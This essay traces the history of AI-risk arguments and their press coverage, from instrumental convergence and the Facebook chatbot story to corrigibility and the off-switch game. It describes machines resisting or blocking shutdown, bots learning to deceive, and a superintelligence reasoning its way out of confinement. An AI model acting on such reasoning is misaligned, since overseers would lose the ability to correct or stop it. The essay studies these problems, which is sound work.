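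Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its present name and stated it more carefully. He first defended what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. He then listed five things that many such machines would probably seek: their own survival, the preservation of their goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

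Bostrom also added exceptions. A machine might, for instance, change its own goals to persuade others that it will keep a promise. Seizing resources may not be worthwhile when the necessary technology is expensive or when rivals are equally strong. But he thought a modest goal offered less protection than it seemed to. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use ever more resources to check that there were 32, as long as checking did not set back any of its goals.

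Compared with the revolt story, the argument has fewer and duller ingredients:

| | Revolt | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The machine wakes up | It can predict the effects of its own actions |
| Motive | Resentment or contempt | Whatever goal it already had |
| Harm to people | The purpose of the attack | A side effect, or a way to remove an obstacle |
| Body | Usually humanlike | Any means of acting, such as an internet connection |
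| Remedy | Destroy the machine | Choose goals and safeguards carefully beforehand |

Awareness is the only element that remains in a weaker form. A machine has to represent itself in its plans, as a navigation system represents the car it is in, but it does not have to feel anything.

Omohundro's language made the two accounts easy to confuse. He told his audience that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He noted that people fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

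### The main objection

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun published the most intuitive objection to the idea that machines will turn on their makers, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because their ancestors evolved those instincts. AI systems did not evolve, so they have no such instincts, and intelligence alone does not create them. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent but largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance.

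Zador and LeCun's argument about instincts works well against Skynet and any other story in which a machine becomes clever and therefore power-hungry. It does not apply to Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on instincts. Zador and LeCun even accepted half of Bostrom's case when they wrote that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Bostrom argued that a machine could seek power to achieve those goals.

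Stuart Russell made this reply when the article came up on Facebook. He described a simple mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and its best plan is to disable a person who might interfere. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that they could correct the goal when problems appeared. Russell offered Facebook itself as a counterexample, because it had once selected posts to maximise clicks and later had to stop. The example could support both men, since Facebook's engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective and had then managed to change it. They still disagreed about whether people would always notice such mistakes in time, and Wiener's 1960 argument had depended on the same question.

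The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a stronger objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). A person fetching someone a cup of coffee does not start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure of getting it. The argument that a machine would do so assumes a single-minded kind of intelligence that people don't have, so it is unclear why anyone should expect it in machines.

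One reply is that the person fetching coffee also wants to keep her friends, stay out of prison and get back to her desk. These other wishes limit what she will do to get the coffee, and Omohundro's machine has none like them. Mitchell's example shows that an intelligent agent can have such limits, but not that a machine will acquire them in training. The same essay describes a test in which Apollo Research told a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "Nothing else matters". That prompt told the chatbot to ignore any such limits, so the test provides little evidence of how systems behave without that instruction. Mitchell still sees a practical danger, and told the magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

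Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, if a second computer would raise a chess robot's chance of winning by only a millionth, it is not obvious that the robot has a reason to steal one. The argument is much more convincing as a warning about machines that pursue one open-ended goal very competently than as a prediction about every intelligent machine.

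### "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man"

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work, partly in response to films. When describing the panel's task, AAAI mentioned the "attention-catching plots" of popular movies about losing control of intelligent machines and asked the panel to address both the myths and the possible realities behind such anxieties.

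In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. It still thought additional research "would be valuable", according to a quotation from the report in *AGI skepticism*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum. In a later memo from Microsoft (2016), Horvitz recalled that the participants had been optimistic overall about what AI would do for people.

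The New York Times illustrated *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) with a photograph of a robot plugging itself into a socket, captioned "Servant now, master later?" The article was more measured than the caption. It reported that the scientists generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and thought that HAL was a long way off. They were more concerned about criminals using AI, lost jobs and robots that could kill autonomously.

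The newspaper had some excuse, because its article relied on interviews and came out in July, a month before the panel's interim report. The organisers had also given reporters reason to expect an emergency by meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists who had halted some of their own experiments gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of altering genes. Fast and Horvitz later cited the article as an example of growing concern about loss of control, although the panel it covered had tried to calm people.

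The headline also held up better than the panel's conclusion. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and that warnings from outside the field had seemed "too alarmist". By then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work.

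### The "Terminator centre"

In November 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They wanted it to study threats to human survival, including AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change.

Price argued that AI could be dangerous without being malicious. He told the university's press office that gorillas are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to gorillas. Hui (2012), in the Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quoted Price's fear of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". This idea is very close to instrumental convergence, and the Associated Press delivered it to newsrooms around the world.

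Many outlets illustrated it with the Terminator anyway. One headline announced that a "Terminator centre" was to open at Cambridge, and The Register, a technology news site, said "Cambridge boffins" feared the "RISE of the MACHINES". In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader checked 16 of the stories. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the Terminator in the text. Only New Scientist's had neither a picture of the Terminator nor a reference to HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger. This was one reader's count of a small selection from well over a hundred stories, but it is the closest thing to a measurement of how the press covered the launch.

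The university's announcement had made the connection easy. It began with Good's ultra-intelligent machine and his work for Kubrick, and it quoted Tallinn's remark that in his pessimistic moments he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than cancer or heart disease. A journalist in a hurry would naturally have led with AI and left out climate change.

A researcher at Oxford, writing about the headlines, blamed a "silliness heuristic", by which people judge from surface features whether an idea deserves any thought. An idea can look silly because it seems absurd, knowing about it would change nothing, or taking it seriously would be embarrassing. Most people would want somebody to find out whether an asteroid would hit the earth if experts disagreed about it, but would laugh at a proposal to study the risk of summoning demons. Pictures of red-eyed robots put AI in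 the same category as the demons before anybody has read the argument. Journalists also copy one another's images and form their own idea of the subject from them, which reinforces the effect.

This explanation is plausible, but no one tested it on readers of these stories. The same researcher saw a problem with the obvious remedy, because a description dull enough to avoid ridicule would probably also fail to attract the public's attention.

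### Hawking, Musk and the demon

The best-known warnings came in 2014. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking, with Stuart Russell and two other scientists, wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", but might also be the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks. They tied the article to a new science fiction film, *Transcendence*. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that a machine could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back.

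Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, used a different image when he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October. He said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and compared developers to the man in the stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control it. A demon, like the jinni in Wiener's bottle, wants to do harm. Musk was talking about overconfidence, but the suggestion of malice came from his own words rather than from a headline writer.

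John Markoff, who had also written the 2009 article, answered them both the following May in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015). He wrote that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". None of the remarks he quoted mentioned self-awareness, and only Musk's reference to a demon suggested that machines would want to do harm.

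He then offered reassuring facts about robots. The US military's research agency DARPA was about to hold the final of a rescue contest in which robots had an hour to complete eight tasks that would take a person less than ten minutes. Reporters had compared the previous round to watching paint dry. The robots needed help getting into the driver's seat of a vehicle, and human operators guided them throughout.

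All of this is good evidence against an imminent Terminator but not against Hawking's warning, since a self-improving machine would not need a robot's physical skills. In the one passage that did bear on his warning, Gill Pratt, who ran the contest, said that machine perception had made extraordinary progress in five years but that "cognition", which robots need for planning, had made little. The slow progress in cognition was a reason to think powerful AI was some way off, though the gains in perception were half of what had made Selman's colleagues more worried.

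Hawking tried to correct this picture in October 2015, answering questions on Reddit. He wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice, and gave the example of someone building a hydroelectric dam, who may flood an anthill without hating ants.

### The apple gatherers

In February 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of two learning agents in a simple video game. Each agent earned a point for every apple it collected. Each could also fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed an agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earned no points. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out.

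The agents mostly collected apples and left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but they fired much more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. In a second game, two agents hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Agents with larger networks cooperated more in this game.

The website ScienceAlert reported that Google's AI had learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations. "Aggressive" was a fair description, since the researchers also used the word as a label for frequent firing. But nothing in the experiment corresponded to stress, and pairing the two words made it sound as if the agents had tempers.

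A plainer explanation is that firing takes time, so an agent surrounded by apples loses points if it stops to aim, whereas an agent with few apples gains by having the field to itself. As in Omohundro's argument, harming the rival was a means to an end, and it largely disappeared when it was no longer useful. But the agents did not plan this. Training strengthened whatever behaviour had led to more apples, so the experiment shows that a harmful method can emerge from a harmless goal, not that a machine will reason its way to one. Journalists writing about the larger networks in the hunting game could instead have reported that cleverer AI was kinder.

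### Two kinds of killer robot

"Killer robot" can mean a machine that rebels and kills its makers, or a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. The second kind may be perfectly obedient. The Royal Society calls Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, "the first killer robot", though he was built to guard Crete and was doing so when he threw stones at approaching ships.

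In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about autonomous weapons that do what they are told. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. They expected such weapons to become cheap and to reach terrorists and dictators, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control".

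A treaty of this kind makes sense against generals and arms dealers, but it would do nothing about a civilian system with a badly chosen goal. Choosing better goals, in turn, would not stop a dictator whose weapons kill exactly as he orders. Journalists had several reasons to confuse the two problems. Hawking and Musk had warned about superintelligence only months before, and had signed the same institute's letter on research priorities in January. Opponents of the weapons had themselves named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, an effective name that also reminded people of the Terminator.

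Zador and LeCun distinguished the two meanings more clearly than most. They listed the use of AI as a weapon among the real risks, and even imagined a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, but these robots would "remain under our command". The distinction is less clear in practice. Without revolting, an autonomous weapon could malfunction and mistake a farmer for a soldier, or it could follow a badly drafted definition of the enemy, as Wiener's war machine might.

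## The off switch

The obvious answer to a machine that turns against its makers is to unplug it. The press used this idea both to reassure and to alarm. A working off switch means people are still in charge, but engineers who rush to use it have presumably seen something frightening. Researchers worried instead that a machine built to pursue a goal might have a reason to interfere with the switch.

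In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, Alan Turing said that if machines could think, they might think more intelligently than people do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes his suggestion that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and his warning that we would still "feel greatly humbled". Turing seems to have cared more about the humbling than about the switch. He assumed the switch would work and did not explain how people would know when to use it.

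The most famous disconnection in film is HAL's in *2001*. Two astronauts shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting the computer, but HAL reads their lips. To prevent the disconnection, it kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by pulling out its memory modules one at a time while it begs him to stop.

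### The Facebook chatbots

On 14 June 2017 Facebook's AI laboratory announced chatbots that could haggle. Its post, *Deal or no deal?*, describes two bots dividing a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each bot, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing. The post also mentions that some of the bots had drifted away from human language, and explains how the researchers had prevented this.

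The first reports were calm. The news agency AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) covered the announcement the same day, and its strangest detail was that the bots could be "sneaky". Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic then noticed what she called "a buried line" about the bots' language. On 16 June, Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared her story with poets as good news. The World Economic Forum used the subheading "Not the singularity, but significant" in *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language*.

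On 20 June The Atlantic printed a sample, in which one bot kept repeating that balls "have zero to me to me to me to me". LaFrance asked the linguist Mark Liberman whether this was a language, and he posted his answers on Language Log in *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*. He thought it was a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but probably not in the sense that English is. He offered to bet a substantial sum that nothing directly descended from it would exist in ten years.

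On 14 July Co.Design, a website of the magazine Fast Company, ran a longer article under the headline "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" Snopes, a fact-checking site, found no fear-mongering in the article. But the article included the sentence "Then they stopped it", which Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* put at the top of its summary. In that sentence, "it" could mean the gibberish or the whole project. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*, which drew on the Co.Design article, reported that the researchers had shut the project down.

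The day after the Co.Design article, Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Snopes suspected that Musk's warning had contributed to the coverage that followed. That is plausible, since a story about Facebook's own AI going wrong was directly relevant to the quarrel.

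The Indian fact-checking site BOOM traced how the story spread from there. On 29 July the website Inquisitr compared the strange dialogue from the Co.Design article to Skynet. Tech Times followed a day later, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets copied IANS. The agency also got the order of events wrong, placing the incident just days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

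By 1 August the story had spread across the English-language press, although Facebook had announced no new experiment since June. The technology site BGR ran the headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo reported that one British tabloid had quoted a robotics professor who thought similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

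### Why the bots stopped using English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) explains the drift through the bots' two stages of training. In the first stage, a neural network learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people paid to haggle online. The resulting bots wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly, giving in too easily. In the second stage, the bots practised against each other. After each negotiation, training made the words a bot had used more or less likely, depending on how many points it had won.

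The points depended only on the deal, so nothing in this second stage rewarded readable English. If both bots kept changing, they could drift away from English together, because a phrase only had to work on the other bot. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave the example of a bot that says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

Lewis and colleagues made two changes. First, they let only one bot learn and kept its partner fixed as the version that imitated people, so a private code would have been of little use because the partner had never learned it. Second, after every four rounds of training for points, they ran one round of imitation on the human negotiations. Both changes appear in the June paper, more than six weeks before the headlines about panic.

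Facebook made the changes for a practical reason. Mike Lewis told Co.Design that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". In a statement to Snopes, he denied that anyone had panicked or shut down the project, but said that "we stopped those experiments", meaning the runs in which the English had gone wrong. Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, but told BOOM that it had "probably" shut them down briefly to do so. The headlines therefore had some basis for saying that the bots were shut down, but none for saying that this was done out of fear.

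This was a small case of a misspecified objective. The researchers wanted the bots to make good deals in English but rewarded them only for making good deals. The bots had no representation of being switched off, and stopping them was as easy as stopping any other program. The episode is therefore very weak evidence about whether an off switch would work on a more capable machine.

The same paper contained a result closer to what alignment researchers worry about. Some bots pretended to want an item worthless to them so they could later "compromise" by giving it up. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". AFP reported this on the first day, and The Independent mentioned it too, but the headlines were about the secret language.

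### The corrections

Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" on 31 July, and corrections appeared quickly. The BBC published one on 1 August, which a radio station in Ghana reposted as *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) listed the Mirror, the Sun, The Independent and the Telegraph among the newspapers with alarmist headlines. Gizmodo, Snopes and BOOM also published corrections.

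Some of the corrections were also slightly inaccurate. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* said the researchers had found and fixed "a software bug". Quartz's *Facebook didn't kill its language-building AI because it was too smart* blamed the bots for being too dumb. But the mistake was in the reward the researchers used to train the software. The software had done what it was trained to do, and some of the unreadable negotiations ended in successful deals.

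The Register also quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, who blamed the companies for part of the hype. He said their laboratories promoted results in a way that most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. His complaint is fair in general, but Facebook's post was sober enough and had included the explanation from the start.

The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) shows how little a correction may change. The newspaper amended the text to clarify that the researchers had not been afraid of the results, and added a note about the change, but it kept "shut down" in the headline, which is the part people share.

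The false version lasted for years. Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, debunked it again when it returned to social media with pictures of scary robots. It came up again in Kahn (2026), *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, after a website where AI agents post messages to one another caused a similar stir.

### The "big red button"

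A year before the chatbot story, many newspapers had run a more comforting story about an off switch, reporting that Google had a "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. The phrase came from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Orseau and Armstrong imagined a human operator pressing such a button. They were studying whether a system that learns from rewards would learn to avoid being stopped. They had not invented the button, since any programmer can add a way to stop a program.

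"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, a worker shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If every trip, interrupted or not, counts as one job, going out earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting. The robot will learn to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot that could disable its shutdown button might learn to do so instead.

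Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate, Q, of how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation. After every action, they move the estimate towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** the reward just received + γ × the value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** the reward just received + γ × the value of the next action the robot *actually takes*

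Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore γ, Q-learning values a trip outside at 1, because carrying in a box is the best thing to do there, even if the worker often prevents it. Sarsa includes the shutdowns, so it values the trip at 0.5.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run a robot that uses it will behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not, but a small change fixes it. With the change, when the worker steps in, the program updates its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the worker forced on it. They also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that needs far too much computation for any real computer to run, and offered it as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent machine must resist being shut down.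 So the newspapers had some reason to connect the paper with dangerous AI.

The proofs depend on conditions that weaken the headline claim. The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out fatal mistakes. The button also has to fail sometimes, because a robot that always stops in the rain never learns what it could have done there. The chance that it stops when somebody presses the button approaches certainty only over time. Most importantly, Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward. Their method prevents interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but does not address Wiener's problem of a machine with the wrong purpose.

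They were also unsure whether all learning methods could be made safe in this way, and named policy search as a doubtful case. Policy search adjusts behaviour directly, without a table of estimated values. Facebook trained its negotiating bots with the early version they cited.

### Corrigibility

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) introduced the result as a contribution to the problem of corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had set out the requirements in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them. HAL fails both of these requirements. A corrigible system should also repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the damage, and it must preserve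 the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

By instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to stay switched on. One way to remove that reason is to pay the machine, in points, for shutting down. Soares and colleagues showed why the payment is hard to get right. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine will earn 10 points if it goes on working, and that there is an even chance that its programmers will press the button. It can give up 1 of the 10 points to block the button, or it can do something that is certain to make them press it. Its expected points are then:

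| Payment for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the button | Provokes a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |

If the reward for being shut down is too small, the machine does best by blocking the button. If it is too large, the machine does best by getting itself shut down, and the surest way may be to do something harmful. In this example, any reward from 8 to 10 avoids both problems, but the range shrinks as the machine loses less by blocking. If it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 works, which is what the machine would have received without a shutdown.

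Even then, the machine is only indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to repair a broken button or to make sure that other machines it builds have one. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five of their requirements for a good shutdown button. The machine had to shut down when someone pressed the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only machines that would also obey, and otherwise do its normal job.

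They doubted that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would help much, because a clever machine would look for a way around them that its programmers had not thought of. They compared adding penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, so that it fights the heating coil. A sensible engineer would redesign the toaster instead.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried such a redesign. Their machine is designed to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action without knowing the action's value to the person, U, and it has three options. It can act without asking, which is worth the average value of U, written E[U]. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch the machine off.

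If the person judges correctly, she will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every bad outcome with zero. This can never be less than acting or switching off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats U as a random draw by "Nature" at the start of the game, and a simple draw is enough to show how it works. Let the action be worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

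| Value of the action | Probability | Machine acts | Machine defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 |
| −20 | 0.2 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | | 4 | 8 |

The machine does twice as well if it leaves the switch alone. It needs no reward or penalty to do so, because a person reaching for the switch gives it useful information about its own goal.

But suppose the person decides wrongly at rate *e*, whether by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. That is 6.8 at an error rate of one in ten, and 4 at one in three, the same as acting without deferring. Above that rate, the machine does better by ignoring the person.

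The machine's confidence also matters. If it is 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5, and deferring becomes the worse choice once the person is wrong more than about 9.5 percent of the time. If it is completely certain, any human error makes deferring worse. Sometimes the machine is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger "a big red off switch".

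A fixed error rate is somewhat unrealistic, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones, and found the same trade-off. They also found that designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use. In their model, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. If it had others, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

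Soares and colleagues had already raised a more serious difficulty. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine is uncertain only about what produces satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty therefore keeps the off switch safe only if the machine is also uncertain about whether it has the right goal.

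"Just unplug it" was good advice for the machines of the time. Microsoft easily withdrew Tay, and Facebook easily stopped its bots. But the advice leaves out what a machine gains by letting people switch it off, which the off-switch game models. A machine has least to gain when it is very sure of its objective and its supervisor is often wrong. The distracted operator in the Uber car was an unreliable supervisor, although the car's software was not calculating whether to trust her. In more recent tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and how often they did so depended heavily on how their instructions were worded.

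## Superintelligence in popular books and documentaries

A machine that people could not switch off would probably have to outwit them. Newspapers rarely had the space to explain how a machine might become that clever, but longer works did. Between 2000 and 2019, one magazine essay and five popular books discussed machines far more intelligent than people, and they disagreed about what the danger was and how to respond. The later books explained alignment research quite accurately. Documentaries of the same period mentioned some of the same ideas, but usually in only a sentence or two.

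### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good first described the process in 1959, according to Muehlhauser's timeline. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead.

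His 1965 paper gave the argument its classic form:

1. People will build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the gains would not shrink so fast that the process petered out.
5. Machines would therefore leave human intelligence far behind.

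Step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from the definition. Good did not state the second half of step 4, but the argument depends on it. An excerpt from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, published on Gizmodo, calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof". The argument is elegant, but without step 4 it proves only that the first such machine could build a slightly better one.

Barrat took his title from Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not explain how to make it docile. He was still optimistic, and his paper begins with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Barrat reports that by 1998 Good had changed his mind and wanted to replace "survival"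 with "extinction".

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea of superintelligence famous as the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress so much that existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. He said such intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

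Vinge had more to say than Good about control. Some writers hoped to confine a superhuman machine and use only its advice. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A prisoner would have 114 years to think for every hour that passed for the jailers, and could surely find helpful advice that would also lead to release. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build less restricted ones. He expected competition to defeat a ban on superhuman machines too. He never explained why a machine would want to harm anyone, and relied mostly on analogies with how people treat animals.

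### Diminishing returns

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that improvements get harder to find. Good considered a version of this objection in 1962. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", but thought it probably did not. An associate editor of the anthology added a note that some problems might delay even a very good AI for a long time, and gave psychical research as an example.

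The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), imagined a 10 percent increase in intelligence that leads to an increase of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Small differences in this pattern matter enormously:

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations (start = 1) | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 117 |
| 10% at first, then half the previous gain | 1.21 | 1.21 |

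In the second row the machines keep improving forever and never become even a quarter more intelligent than the first.

Bostrom gave the same disagreement a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, that effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, growth slows.

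François Chollet, who created the widely used machine learning library Keras, thinks growth will be linear at best. In *The Singularity is not coming*, he argued that science has progressed at a steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He later said in an interview for the AI Podcast that this happens because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. For example, a theorist who works faster still has to wait for laboratory results.

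Computer chips provide good evidence for this. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, the capacity of chips doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind this growth fell eighteenfold. Thorstad also cites work that found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance.

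These figures can support the other side too, since chips did keep improving exponentially for more than forty years. The industry overcame an eighteenfold fall in productivity by putting in more labour and money. A company with human-level AI researchers could add labour by copying them, if it had enough computers to run them. Chollet's scientists also all had ordinary human brains, so their history shows what happens when people add more researchers, not when researchers become more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky continued the dispute in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), a long answer to a later essay by Chollet. Arguments of this kind cannot settle the question, because it is quantitative.

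A machine could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. If the limit on machine intelligence is well above human intelligence, a machine that reached it slowly could still outwit people. Slower progress would matter mainly because it would give people time to find their mistakes, which was Wiener's concern in 1960.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In 1998 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and came away worried. Joy (2000) explained why in a long Wired article, *Why the future doesn't need us*. He quoted a passage from a book by Kurzweil in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better than they do. Eventually society depends on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed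 three people with his bombs, though Kurzweil's book named him only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to outbid people for matter and energy until they could no longer afford to live. In both scenarios, people lose control through a series of choices that each seem sensible, without any machine rebelling or misreading its instructions. Most later books treated this possibility only briefly.

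But Joy's main concern was self-replication, which he thought robots would share with engineered organisms and microscopic machines. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, while "one bot can become many". This argument treats robots like germs and makes their intelligence almost irrelevant. His most vivid example was "gray goo", a mass of tiny, unintelligent machines that copy themselves until they have consumed all life.

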